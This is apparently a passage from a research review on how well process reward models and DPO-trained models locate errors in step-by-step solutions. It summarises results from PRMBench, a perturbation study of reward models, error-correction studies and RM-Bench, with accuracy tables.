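Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of error graders miss in *PRMBench*. They had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions and labeled over 83,000 steps. Their score combines performance on right and wrong steps, and random guessing gets 50. People scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8. Some of the planted flaws, such as redundant but true steps, have little to do with one-number corrections. On steps that contradict an established fact, the best model scored 74.5 and people 84.8.

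The accuracy on right and wrong steps reveals a strong bias toward approval:

| Grader | Right steps approved | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |

If a method such as VPPO used a scorer like the first two to find the first error, it would often place the error at a later step or miss it. It would then give the faulty step the same credit as the correct ones.

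A scorer that is bad at finding errors can still be useful for choosing among finished answers. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to each problem. Math-Shepherd scored only 47.0 on finding errors, below random guessing, but the solutions it picked were right 74.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 65.5 on finding errors and picked right solutions 73.4% of the time. Across all seven PRMs, the two abilities were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). That correlation is not very informative by itself, because the PRMs were so close at picking solutions that their order could easily be due to chance. Still, success at picking answers is poor evidence that a scorer can locate mistakes.

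In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how the scores of two PRMs responded to changes that should affect a solution's score and changes that shouldn't. Rewording a solution or changing its length moved the scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so the PRMs weren't simply reacting to style. When the researchers inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM lowered its score by about 1 for some solutions and hardly at all for many others. Skywork's PRM reacted less overall.

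The results reversed when Tiwari and colleagues paired a solution with an unrelated problem. Skywork's PRM typically lowered its score by about 0.8, while the score from Qwen's PRM largely stayed high. A grader whose score depends little on the question could miss a copying error, as when a solution starts with 27 boxes instead of 17 and multiplies correctly from there.

### Finding an error and correcting it

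Finding a mistake and correcting it are separate abilities. In 2023, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested each in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. The models struggled to find even unambiguous mistakes in step-by-step solutions. When the researchers supplied the location and had the model redo the solution from there, accuracy improved. A small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a large model prompted to look for them.

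One mechanism may be the surface check that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in small models, which happens before the models have fully computed the result. If a solution wrongly says "17 × 24 = 418" and ends with "418 pencils", such a check would find nothing wrong because the two numbers match.

When given a worked solution, the more recent models in Qiu and Agarwal's study similarly flagged few errors but recovered from most. This gap between flagging errors and recovering from them may also explain why Son and colleagues' judges did much better with pairs. The two texts in a pair differ only at the planted error, so a judge can locate it by comparing them and then only has to decide which version is true.

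Knowing where an error is helps only if the model can also produce the correct content. Producing it was the obstacle in Intervention Training and in Gemma's attempts to correct false claims. The error in "17 × 4 = 78" is easy to correct because most models can do the multiplication on a second attempt.

### What preference training teaches about the location

The benchmarks in this section measure what a finished model can do. A model that picks out 418 as the error may have learned how from arithmetic in its original training text, and a preference pair may have added nothing. To measure the pair's effect, an experimenter has to isolate the change that preference training made.

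DPO provides a way to do this, because it implies a score for every token:

$$s_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

The scores are all zero before training. Suppose training raises the probability of 408 from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers that of 418 from 0.3 to 0.1. If β = 0.1, the score is then +0.03 for 408 and −0.11 for 418. If the scores elsewhere in the wrong answer stay near zero, they correctly identify 418 as the error.

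In the 2024 paper *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret a DPO model as one that has learned a value for each token. They took a summary of a post about a job interview and planted errors in the salary and the level of the position. Although the model had trained only on preferences between whole answers, its token scores changed mainly at the false statements.

This is direct evidence that whole-answer training can teach a model something about where errors are, but it consists of a few examples. Even if three randomly chosen examples had all worked, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 37%, and researchers tend to publish their clearest cases. The post also contained the correct facts, so the model could find the errors by comparing the summary with the post. It would have no such source to check when multiplying numbers or recalling a date from memory.

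Part of the agreement between the two summaries is also automatic, because tokens before the first difference have identical contexts and so must have the same scores. A harder test would give the model only the wrong answer and check whether the lowest-scoring token is the error. This test could miss an error if the wrong token was already very unlikely before training, since its likelihood may hardly change and its score may be near zero. It could also flag a harmless phrase that scores low because annotators disliked its style.

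Liu and colleagues provide larger numbers, but only for whole answers. They added up the token scores of DPO models trained on four preference datasets and used the totals to choose between the right and wrong answers in *RM-Bench*:

| Training data | DPO scores | Ordinary reward model | DPO model's probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
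| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

A DPO model's scores all start at zero, so any accuracy above 50% in the first column must come from preference training. The gain is small, at 7.5 to 12.1 points, and includes the safety pairs, in which the two answers differ greatly. The last column leaves out the reference model and shows that the trained model's own probabilities are a poor guide to which answer is better. These figures measure whether the model ranks two answers correctly, so they don't show which tokens determined the ranking.

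Other studies address the question only indirectly. Uesato and colleagues trained a separate scorer on final-answer labels rather than preferences, and it learned something about wrong steps. TAB-PO's gradient measurements show which tokens the training signal reached, but not whether the model could later point to an error. The value estimates that drop at an error come from a model trained specifically to predict success. Models trained with SFS-DPO flag some of their wrong steps, but the method explicitly teaches them to do so.

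A direct test would be to train a model with DPO on one-token corrections and run *ProcessBench* before and after training. Researchers could also compute the token scores for a few hundred new wrong answers, without their corrected versions, and count how often the lowest-scoring token is the marked error. Comparing that count with the counts for randomly chosen tokens and for the tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probability would show how much of the result came from the corrections.
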